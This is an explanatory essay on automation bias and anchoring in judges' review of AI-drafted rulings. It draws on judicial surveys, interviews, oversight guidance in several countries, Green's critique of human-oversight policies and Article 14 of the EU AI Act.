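# Automation bias and anchoring in judges' review of AI-generated drafts

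## Automation bias, anchoring and the judge's review of an AI draft

Courts in several countries let judges use artificial intelligence to prepare rulings if a judge reviews the text and takes responsibility for it. Suppose a civil court judge opens the file of a contract dispute and finds that AI has already drafted a ruling. The draft awards the claimant €40,000 and gives four pages of reasons, with citations to statutes and earlier cases. The judge may sign, alter or discard it. Once signed, it binds the parties as much as a ruling the judge wrote alone.

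An AI draft is text that a language model produces for a judge to review and sign, whether it is a whole ruling or part of one. The judge's review keeps the decision human only if the judge would notice a bad draft and would not simply drift towards the draft's answer where the law allows several. Psychologists have described two tendencies that cast doubt on whether judges meet these conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when the output is wrong. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or position on a later judgment, even when that starting point is irrelevant.

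### How AI drafts reach judges

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train it on huge amounts of writing, and users direct it with a written instruction called a prompt. Given the pleadings in a case and a few earlier rulings to imitate, it can write a complete judgment within minutes. The draft sounds equally confident whether or not its law and facts are right, so its style gives a reviewer little help in finding mistakes.

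Interviews in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) show that judges in Brazil turn to the AI draft at different points in their work. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, who moved to a civil court with a very heavy caseload, refined a general prompt for Gemini that covers the points to analyse in each type of case and the legal positions he usually takes. In complex cases, he studies the file first and then works through it with the model, usually giving it some direction. In repetitive cases, he sometimes enters only the general prompt, and he and his staff then check the result against the file and decide whether the approach was right. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a state judge in São Paulo, reads the file, decides the case, and only then asks Claude for a draft modelled on his earlier rulings. He thinks that discussing the merits with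 an AI before deciding would bias the judge. His routine is close to what researchers might call a decide-first order, in which the judge reaches and records a view before seeing any AI output on the outcome.

Judges often receive AI-generated drafts through their staff. An assistant in one Brazilian chambers told Galf that a colleague was producing much more work with AI, that the work contained errors, and that their superior did not review it closely. The state court of Minas Gerais has its own drafting tool, which logs the judge, the case and the prompts, but an assistant elsewhere in the state said his chambers still used ChatGPT and other private tools without telling anyone. In the United States, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, PYMNTS reported. Lawyers had alerted the judges to the mistakes.

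Rules on judges' use of AI also vary. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which regulates the country's courts, has permitted AI since February 2025 so long as humans supervise it and judges do not delegate the decision. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) summarises a manual from the judicial school of Rio de Janeiro that allows AI at almost every stage of preparing a ruling, from the first summary of the file to the final revision. The manual's motto is "AI supports. The judge decides." In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the policy bars the use of generative AI for decisions and legal reasoning but allows it for translation and administration if someone verifies the results.

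### How many judges use AI

The best figures on individual judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges by email in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, selected by 30.0%, while 15.5% selected document review.

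Very few judges reported anything like the contract dispute case. They could tick as many uses as applied. Of the 110 who answered the question, 1.8% (two judges) used AI to draft orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases, 2.7% used it to edit them, 4.5% said it informed their decisions, and 1.8% ticked "make decisions".

These numbers are uncertain. Fewer than one in four of the judges replied, and the margin of error of about nine percentage points covers only random sampling error. It does not account for the possibility that AI enthusiasts, or judges with nothing to hide, were more likely to answer. Jaitley and colleagues also did not define "AI". Fifteen judges who had named a tool they used later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", and three of them were weekly users. The judges' reports on their staff are even less reliable. They put staff use somewhat above their own for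 nearly every task, yet several did not know what their clerks did and so may be signing AI drafts without knowing it.

A third of the responding judges permitted their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge highlighted by LawNext, a legal technology news site, allowed AI but had a firm policy against using it to generate the content of orders or opinions.

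The survey is a year old, and later reports suggest wider use in drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* reported in March 2026 that federal judges were trying out AI for jury instructions and procedural histories, both of which can end up in a case's official papers. The National Center for State Courts, a US research body, questioned judges it had picked as early adopters. All of them used generative AI, and some drafted written work with it, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Because of how the judges were chosen, the results show what keen users do with the technology but not how common such users are.

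Brazil is further along, though most of its figures count institutions. In a 2025 study by the CNJ and the United Nations Development Programme, 45.8% of courts and judicial councils reported using generative AI, mainly to generate, improve and summarise legal documents (Justen, *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros*, 2026). By July 2026, 94% of the judiciary's bodies were using some kind of AI, according to Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026). Neither percentage measures the share of judges who sign AI drafts, since a court counts as a user even if only one office has the software.

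In December 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported CNJ data showing that judges' use of AI had risen sharply and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclosed it. Brazilian rules make disclosure in the ruling optional, although the courts' internal systems must log the use. Without disclosure, neither the losing party nor an outside researcher can tell which rulings began as AI drafts, so nobody outside the court can compare their quality with that of other rulings.

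There is less evidence for England and Wales. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) describes a justice system that is adopting AI faster than anyone can produce independent evidence of its effects, and in which no pilot or evaluation covers judges' informal use. Senior judges there may be slower to let AI draft their judgments. Burges Salmon's *How does the UK judiciary perceive AI for judicial work* summarises a UK focus group in which judges of the higher courts appeared to want to write their judgments themselves.

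### Trust in a source and the pull of a starting point

Automation bias depends on trust. Researchers first studied it among pilots and other operators of automated equipment, who had good reason to rely on instruments that were nearly always right. A judge who has checked the citations in two hundred drafts and found no errors will probably check the next draft less closely. This is reasonable while the drafts are sound, but it makes a bad citation easier to miss. If the judge then learns that the tool is unreliable, that trust should fall and the judge should return to checking closely.

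Anchoring can affect a judge even if the judge does not trust the draft. In laboratory experiments, people's estimates move towards a number even when they have watched it come from a roll of dice. In the contract case, the judge might think the draft's reasoning on damages worthless, strike it out, work through the evidence and award €45,000. The same judge might have awarded €70,000 if they had started from a blank page. The award is an override (any decision that departs from the machine's recommendation), but it is still close to the draft's figure. Warning this judge that the tool is unreliable would do little good, because the judge already believes that.

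Anchoring can affect a decision most when the answer lies on a scale, as with damages, the length of a sentence or a share of fault, and no one can point to a single right figure. Automation bias matters just as much for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cited case exists. Anchoring also does not depend on a machine, since a claimant's demand or a clerk's memo can serve as an anchor just as well. A judge who does not know that a clerk used ChatGPT can be trusting only the clerk, not the machine, but the number in the draft still anchors the judge just as strongly.

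Judges can partly guard against misplaced trust in a clerk by learning the clerk's weaknesses, which is harder to do with a machine. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge near São Paulo who encourages her staff to avoid AI, told Galf that when people write by hand, she knows each one's weaknesses and where to look harder. AI text, she said, can seem good and be invented. She therefore asks her staff to tell her when they have used AI and for what.

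Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine suggested it. Suppose an AI draft gives the wrong filing date for a claim and concludes that the claimant sued too late. The judge dismisses the claim, although the court's stamp on the first page of the file shows that it arrived in time. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point it out. For example, a draft might leave out the defendant's plea that a clause in the contract caps the damages, but deal correctly with every argument it mentions. The judge sees no gap in the text and awards the full sum.

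Commission errors appear in the text of the draft. An assistant told Galf about a ruling that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it after one of the parties questioned it. A US judge told Jaitley et al. about a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. A reviewer who compares each statement in the draft with its source will find mistakes like these. Legal research tools that draw on databases of real cases make invented citations less likely, though Jaitley et al. add that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove.

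Omission errors are harder to catch, because a judge can check every line of the draft and still miss them. To find them, the judge has to read the file itself, or at least the parties' submissions, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. Queiroz raises the same difficulty about the Rio manual, arguing that a tool that selects and arranges the material can influence how the judge sees the facts, even if the judge alone decides. To address this, the manual requires that the sources be preserved, that contradictory information be flagged and that a human check the results. Flagging is of limited help, because it depends partly on the tool itself to detect the contradiction.

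### How researchers measure over-reliance

A good reviewer accepts a machine's draft when it is right. Researchers therefore compare people's decisions made with the machine's help against an unaided baseline, which is how the same kind of reviewer decides the same cases without it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice in a case one would have decided correctly unaided, while appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice in a case one would have got wrong. One judge in the federal survey described a worry close to over-reliance. Even with human staff, the judge feared to "gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" when working alone, and thought the risk greater with AI.

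In an invented set of 1,000 cases, each case has a clearly right and a clearly wrong outcome. Judges working unaided get 80 of them wrong. A language model writes a draft for every case, and 50 of the drafts are wrong. Unaided judges would also have erred in 10 of those 50 cases, so their other 70 errors fall among the 950 cases with correct drafts. A judge who reviews all the drafts corrects 30 of the 50 wrong ones and wrongly changes 10 correct ones.

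| | Draft right (950 cases) | Draft wrong (50 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by unaided judges | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Errors after review of the drafts | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Change | 60 fewer | 10 more | 50 fewer |

Errors fall from 80 to 30 overall, but in the 50 cases with a bad draft, the reviewing judge errs 20 times where unaided judges would have erred 10 times, a net increase of 10. Over-reliance could account for between 10 and 20 of those errors. It accounts for 10 if the 20 errors include all 10 cases that an unaided judge would have got wrong anyway, and for all 20 if the reviewing judge got those 10 cases right.

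The judge in this example changed 40 drafts and accepted 960, an acceptance rate of 96%. A flawless reviewer would have accepted 95%, so the judge's rate is not proof of rubber-stamping. A second judge who received the same drafts could accept all 50 bad ones and change 40 good ones for the worse. This judge's acceptance rate would also be 96%, but the result would be 90 errors, more than judges make with no drafts at all. Because the two acceptance rates are the same, distinguishing the judges requires knowing which drafts were wrong. Establishing over-reliance also requires knowing how often judges err without drafts.

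Both are hard to get in real courts because nobody can watch the same judge decide the same case afresh, once with a draft and once without. Experimenters instead assign people at random to work with or without the machine and compare the groups, which yields net figures like those in the table. Or they ask each person for an answer, show the machine's advice, and ask again. With this second design they can see who switched from right to wrong, but it may understate the problem, because someone who has already committed to an answer may resist bad advice better than someone who starts from the draft. In a planted-error test, researchers put mistakes into drafts, so they know for certain which drafts are wrong, and count how many mistakes the reviewer catches. The reviewing judge in the example would catch 30 out of 50, but that score does not show how many of the 20 missed mistakes the same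 judge would have made unaided.

This kind of count largely misses anchoring. The judge who moved the award from €40,000 to €45,000 is recorded as having changed the draft, and if the law allows any figure between €40,000 and €70,000, there is no error to record either. To detect anchoring, a researcher has to give similar judges the same case with different starting figures and compare their awards.

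### A correct decision and the judge's own decision

In the invented example, a judge who signed all 1,000 drafts without reading them would make 50 errors, compared with 80 for an unaided judge and 30 for a careful reviewer. Anyone who cares only about the number of correct rulings would have to prefer the judge who signs without reading to the unaided judge, and the careful reviewer to both. Many people would still object that no judge had decided those 1,000 cases, and a lower error rate does not answer that objection. A judge can also study the file, weigh the arguments and reach a decision that is fully the judge's own but wrong in law.

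Official guidance tends to call for both independent judgment and verification of the AI's output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that an advisory committee to the New York state courts concluded that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and recommended that they independently validate AI output before relying on it. Validation mainly tests whether the draft is correct. A judge can confirm that every cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for without considering whether the claimant should win.

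Much of the disagreement about AI drafts arises because people have different halves of this requirement in mind. Evidence on errors can show whether judges who review drafts decide correctly more often than judges who work alone. Whether the decisions are the judges' own is harder to observe, but it can affect who wins. In the contract dispute, suppose that the law would support either party and that the judge had instead received an equally competent draft in favour of the defendant. If the judge would have signed that one too, the draft determined the outcome, and neither ruling would have contained a mistake for an appeal court to find.

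## The view that review by a responsible judge is enough

Many judges think that a judge who reviews an AI draft properly and takes responsibility for the result has done what the office requires. They point out that judges have never written every word they sign. In the United States, law clerks, often recent graduates, draft many opinions, and parties submit proposed orders that the judge can sign or amend. These judges consider a ruling that began as a clerk's draft to be the judge's own, and they see no reason to treat one that began as an AI draft differently.

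Judges also have more practice than most people in doubting what they are told. In an ordinary trial, each side offers a persuasive but incomplete account, and the judge must find the weaknesses in both. The judge then gives public reasons, under their own name, to a losing party who will look for mistakes and may appeal. Judges can evidently disagree with machines too, since they have often overridden risk scores (statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court).

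In *Judging AI* (2025), the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez argues that judges who accept AI output uncritically risk their reputations and reversal rates, so judges rather than court administrators should choose their tools. He sees "some irony" in trusting judges with life-or-death decisions but not with the choice of a tool. He also does not think a ban would protect anyone from a lazy judge, who could just as easily copy the winning party's brief. In England, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, said it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that does not exist, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026).

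Supporters also expect drafts to give judges more time for the parts of a case that need them most. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, quotes a UK judge who complained that three-quarters of an English judgment is facts, statutes and the parties' arguments, and who wanted AI to write all of that and leave the judge to add the decision.

Reputation and appeals work best against visible errors. Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, the two US judges who acknowledged AI errors in 2025, corrected the invented citations and false quotations after lawyers pointed them out. Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. A supporter could fairly say that the safeguards worked, though late. But if a draft had nudged either judge from one defensible outcome to another, the lawyers would have had no visible error to point out.

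### How judges describe their own use

Rodriguez tested AI drafting on a case about a Texas election law that had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. He loaded the record into Merlin, a document-search tool that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He asked for drafts only after publishing his own ruling on the claims, so the drafts could not influence it.

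His first prompt asked for an opinion on whether a restriction on paid canvassing around mail-in ballots violated free speech. Only two or three of the 12 pages he got back were relevant. Others dealt with different parts of the law or with parties who had already left the case. The draft applied the same legal test as Rodriguez, strict scrutiny, which is very demanding of laws that limit speech. But the parties had disagreed about whether that test applied, and he suspected the model had adopted the plaintiffs' position simply because they had filed more briefs. A reviewer who already favoured strict scrutiny would have found nothing to correct in that choice, although the number of briefs has no bearing on which test is right.

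In the second prompt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact and told the model in detail what to cover. He found the results impressive, with specific and accurate examples of events that campaign groups had cancelled or scaled back. But he asked for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and none of the prompt's five headings covered evidence that it had not. He acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the prompt. Doing so does little harm when the judge has already weighed the evidence and wants help setting out the result. A judge who had not yet decided could get a one-sided draft and take the evidence itself to be one-sided. Current models are far better than the one he used and would probably stray less from the question, but they would still follow a slanted instruction.

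In the 2025 article, Rodriguez said that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file. By the following spring, he sometimes did. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that he does this after deciding the case, in areas of law he knows especially well. Before hearings, he has AI produce chronologies that used to take his clerks half an hour to an hour, and he may ask it for questions to put to the lawyers. He calls it "an extra set of eyes".

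Other judges describe the draft as a starting point. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that a judge with a draft can "plus it up" with facts and case law, which takes less time than starting from scratch. He and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge testing a tool called Learned Hand, say they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule. Patterson tells his judges and staff not to let it replace their judgment. But a judge looking for material to complete a draft may pay less attention to material that contradicts it.

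Birss instead writes the judgment himself, then uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks for inconsistencies. He said in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) that he does not always agree with the results but has clarified wording because of them. Because his decision and reasons come first, the AI cannot anchor them the way a ready-made draft could.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen interviewed 12 UK judges in three focus groups in 2025, mostly about how they might use AI in future. One judge said that nobody else would write any part of a judgment they handed down. They said an assistant might analyse the cases or prepare a chronology, but they would then go to the cases and documents themselves. Another judge was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by turning the paperwork into a short summary and a suggested answer. The suggested answer would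 be an anchor in every file that judge read.

The judges disagreed less about who should find the facts at trial. Several thought that AI could set out the facts on appeal, where a lower court has already established them, but not in a trial court, where finding them may depend on deciding who is telling the truth. The complaint about three-quarters of a judgment therefore applies better to appeals than to a trial like the contract dispute. Five of the 12 judges sat on the Supreme Court and only one in the county court, so their views are weak evidence about judges with heavy caseloads, who have the most reason to rely on drafts.

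All these accounts depend on the judges' own descriptions of how they work. A judge can sincerely report making every decision independently and still be wrong, because people often do not notice when a starting point has influenced them.

### Official texts that rely on the judge's responsibility

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". Before signing, they "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance covers invented cases and biases in the data used to train models, but it does not mention automation bias or over-reliance. The reading requirement helps against both, since a judge who knows the file can spot what a draft leaves out, but the guidance does not specify whether the judge should read the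 file before or after the AI output.

In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* supplemented the October 2025 guidance, which remains current. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning. The judiciary has run pilots, partly to learn how much checking AI output needs. The pilots covered tasks such as summaries, chronologies and redaction, but not drafting judgments.

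The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. The guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify" all AI output and reminds them that they are "accountable for all work performed with the assistance of AI". The letter does not mention automation bias or over-reliance.

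Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed automation bias in an April 2025 judgment by Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah. He supported using AI for research and drafting in the country's overburdened courts, but held that responsibility for the accuracy of decisions "rests entirely with the judge". Delegating the core of a decision to AI would be misconduct, according to extracts in 24 News HD's *Artificial intelligence can't substitute judge's decision-making*. The News' *Supreme Court issues landmark ruling on AI regulation in legal system* (2025) reports that he warned of automation bias by name and told judges always to verify AI output. Rabia Mustafa, a legal researcher, reads the judgment as allowing AI to suggest outcomes and draft documents, as long as the judge keeps final authority. Verification would help the judge catch a wrong citation, but a suggested outcome could still anchor the judge's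 decision. Pakistan's judicial policy committee issued national guidelines a year later, according to Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026).

A rule that makes the judge responsible settles who answers for a mistake. It also gives the judge a reason to look for mistakes, especially embarrassing ones like invented cases. But whether the judge looks, and for how long, depends on how much time the judge has that day.

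### AI drafts and clerks' drafts

The comparison with clerks fits some countries better than others. Justices of the UK Supreme Court usually write their own judgments, so signing AI drafts would break with their tradition. Even in American chambers, where clerks draft opinions, a language model differs from a clerk in ways that affect review.

If a clerk's draft in the contract dispute leaves out the clause that caps the damages, the judge can ask why, and the clerk can explain whether they missed it or thought it did not apply. A language model will also produce an explanation on request, but this is newly generated text and may not reflect what caused the omission. Rodriguez could only guess why Merlin's draft had applied strict scrutiny. His staff could easily check Merlin's sources, though, because its summaries linked to the supporting testimony.

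According to *Beyond the Anecdotes*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's account of a 2026 webinar, judges can learn a tool's weaknesses, much as they learn a clerk's, and some early adopters tried AI on presentations and teaching materials before using it in court work. But a vendor can change the underlying model without renaming the product, so judges may not know about the change as they would know about a new clerk. Merlin has added other models since Rodriguez tested it, so what he learned about its weaknesses may be out of date.

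Clerks share the judge's duty to the court, and a clerk who hides a serious doubt about a draft risks their career, a risk that a language model does not face. Supporters can answer that the judge was always supposed to check the work, so the clerk's sense of duty was never the main safeguard. But a busy chambers can skip that check. Judges Wingate and Neals attributed their errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. In letters that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts forwarded to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they said the drafts had gone out by mistake before the usual review in chambers.

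Finally, judges are familiar with the ways people go wrong. A party's proposed order will favour that party, so the judge knows which way to correct it. An AI draft may favour one side without that warning. The Cyberjustice Laboratory gives the example of a judge who asks for a legal framework for employment discrimination claims and gets one that favours the defence, because more online commentary takes the defence's side. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but a citation check would not catch it. One judge in the UK focus groups described an AI answer that found the right case but stated the opposite of what it had decided, in language taken from the case itself. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a judge who did not know the case could easily miss one.

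Supporters can fairly reply that clerks' drafts also shape outcomes without the parties seeing it, so anyone who accepts this influence from a clerk needs a reason to reject it from AI. A clerk chooses which facts to emphasise and which precedents to discuss, and the judge may follow the draft without realising that a different one would have led to a different decision. In England and Wales, judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

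The reply also weakens the argument from tradition. Courts have long used clerks, which shows that they accept the practice, but not that judges catch clerks' mistakes or resist their framing. Appeal courts have also criticised judges for signing parties' text word for word. AI drafting differs in scale too, because clerks in different chambers have different leanings, while thousands of judges may use the same model and receive drafts with the same slant.

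### Attention and time

Review is enough only if judges read the file as well as the draft, and do so as carefully after two hundred sound drafts as they did at the start. The time that drafts save therefore cannot come from reading less. The Cyberjustice Laboratory is hopeful, and suggests that judges could use the time to explain decisions and talk to people who have no lawyer. But the time may go to deciding more cases instead. Patterson told Wu that filings keep increasing and that courts have to find a way to meet the need, and Shah also valued AI partly as a way to reduce Pakistan's backlog.

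Suppose the judge in the contract dispute used to spend four hours on each case of this kind, two reading and weighing the evidence and two writing. Checking and editing an AI draft takes 40 minutes instead of the two hours spent writing. The judge can now issue 50% more rulings and still spend two hours reading and weighing the evidence in each case. If the court expects twice as many rulings as before, the judge has two hours for each case, which leaves 80 minutes for reading and weighing the evidence, a third less than before.

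Judges also have to know which parts of a case to spend the saved time on. One judge in the UK focus groups feared that people who rely on AI's account of the documents would stop going to the documents themselves, where a judge may come across something that doesn't fit while browsing. If the draft in the contract dispute presents the damages as routine and leaves out the cap, the judge may spend the extra time on the wrong part of the case.

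## The view that review becomes a formality

Critics of AI drafting agree that the judge who signs a ruling is responsible for it, but they doubt that the judge will keep doing the work that gives the signature its value. They argue that even a diligent judge can stop doing it. A draft saves time only if the judge does not redo the work behind it, so the judge checks what is on the page, which is easier than noticing what is missing. Each good draft makes the judge less careful with the next one, and eventually the judge is responsible for decisions that the drafts determine.

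### Why saved time and real review conflict

In the contract dispute, the draft cut the judge's writing time from two hours to 40 minutes but didn't change the two hours spent reading and weighing the evidence. The time saved does no harm if writing only records a decision the judge has already made, but critics think judges do some of their deciding as they write. A judge who tries to explain why the claimant should get €70,000 may find that one of the reasons doesn't hold up and go back to the file. This is less likely when the judge is editing a fluent paragraph in support of €40,000.

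Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls this the "First Draft Trap". He argues that someone who starts from an AI draft has let the draft set the direction and framing, and that the editing that follows, "no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking". He suggests asking the AI for three ways to frame the problem, with the best argument for each and its worst weakness, before asking for a draft. Martin runs a legal AI company and writes about lawyers, who have to come up with a strategy themselves. Judges are better protected, but only if they read the parties' submissions, which already contain at least one alternative to whatever the draft proposes.

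A judge could instead verify everything in the draft, but some statements take much longer to check than others. Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute or two, while checking that "no witness contradicted the claimant" means going through all the testimony. The courts of Quebec, which issued guidelines for their judges in August 2026, warn that the need to verify can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

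Even checking every statement in a draft does not cover what the draft leaves out. In Norway, the Gulating Court of Appeal set aside a district court's order that neither reported nor discussed the claimant's argument but listed several arguments that nobody had made, according to Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026). The headline refers to suspected use of AI. If the suspicion is right, the judge missed both an omission and several inventions. The inventions were visible in the draft, so this judge may not have compared it with the file at all. The claimant knew which argument was missing, but an omission that neither party notices would not reach an appeal court.

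The legal scholars Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks think the damage can start before the judge weighs anything. Most guidelines focus on judges' discretion, their freedom to choose between outcomes. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026) describes a more basic capacity, which lets judges register which facts matter and give them their due. A judge might choose freely between two outcomes after a draft had already sorted the facts into important ones and background. Their work draws on moral philosophy, so it helps explain what a judge could lose but doesn't measure how often that happens.

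The third step, falling vigilance, follows from the amount of checking done for each wrong draft. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, 50 drafts were wrong, or one in 20. If a thorough check takes two hours, a judge spends 40 hours checking for every wrong draft. If a better model gets only ten drafts wrong, the figure rises to 200 hours. The check becomes harder to justify to a court with a backlog, although a party who receives one of those ten drafts is no better off than before.

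As models improve, it gets harder for critics to argue that careless review leads to more wrong rulings than judges make unaided, at least where there is a right answer. They can still object that no judge decided the case.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

The best-known version of the fourth step predates AI drafts. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the machine, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information for themselves.

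Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. Reviewers who are free to override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases, explanations can increase their trust in bad advice, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, though Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

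This applies only partly to AI drafts. A judge given a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend, but a draft has reasons and citations, and reading a cited case is much quicker than finding it. Green's point is more convincing for the parts of a ruling that cannot be looked up, such as whether a witness was honest or how much a broken contract cost the claimant. To check those, the judge has to form a view of the evidence, which is the same work as deciding them without a draft.

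The other flaw, in Green's view, is that an oversight rule makes a doubtful tool acceptable without improving it. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds it contradictory to allow the score but not let it change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

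AI drafts can avoid this contradiction because they can save writing time without changing any outcome. A judge gets this benefit by deciding before asking for a draft, as Dezem does in São Paulo. But a judge who reads the draft before deciding has to claim, like the Wisconsin court, that the result would have been the same anyway.

Oversight rules also shift blame to the people who use a tool. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who choose a tool should be accountable for it, since those who operate it have little say. Many judges have more say than a Detroit detective, and Rodriguez insists on choosing his own tools. But when a court administration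 buys a drafting tool and then doubles the number of rulings it expects from judges, a rule that makes the judge fully accountable also makes the judge responsible for the consequences of both decisions.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing the human reviewer or banning all algorithms. It has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify in writing why it is appropriate for that kind of decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with laypeople and then move to practitioners, and monitoring would continue once the tool is in use. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the agency's report before anyone uses the tool.

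Green argues that the more discretion a decision needs, the smaller the machine's role should be. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the machine can do most of the work. If it needs a lot, people should mainly decide, and they should use even a trustworthy tool only if research shows that it helps. In a civil court, an undisputed claim for an unpaid invoice would be close to the first kind of decision, and the damages in the contract dispute would be the second.

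For courts, the first stage could include a planted-error test of the drafting tool with working judges. The second stage is more awkward because a parliament or ministry that approved judges' tools would gain influence over how an independent judiciary reasons. The courts could approve the tools themselves, but then the institution that wanted to save time would also decide whether the tool was safe.

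### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union legislators have at least identified the problem. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A drafting tool sold to courts fits this description more easily than a general chatbot that a judge uses on their own initiative.

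Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the provider must enable the overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so Article 14 does not mention anchoring, which can affect even a judge who heeds the warning about automation bias.

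Providers of court tools do not yet have to comply with the duties for Annex III systems. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The content of the human oversight duties did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly gave Brussels more time.

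When the duties apply, Laux and Ruschemeier expect them to be hard to use, partly because they fall on the wrong party, the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness and training, which are up to the deployer, here the court. A provider could put a warning above every draft, but it cannot stop the court from giving the judge twice as many cases. Article 26 obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think that this can include a duty to deal with automation bias, although no such duty is written in the article. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a mere notice requirement.

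Proving a breach would also be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to create awareness. But a single decision rarely shows bias, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. A log might show that a judge signed a four-page draft three minutes after opening it, which would suggest inattention unless the judge had studied the file and decided the case the day before.

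An expert who wants to show that bias changed the outcome also needs to know the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that law has no standard of correctness outside legal procedure, because the only way to assess a judgment is through another legal proceeding. This is a serious obstacle for questions such as the amount of damages. It matters less for a wrong filing date or an invented case, where anyone can establish the error by checking the file or a database.

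A provider that fears a fine might also encourage judges to reject too many drafts, including correct ones, which would harm the parties. Because the Act warns only against accepting too much, Laux and Ruschemeier think it may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that a human still makes the decision.

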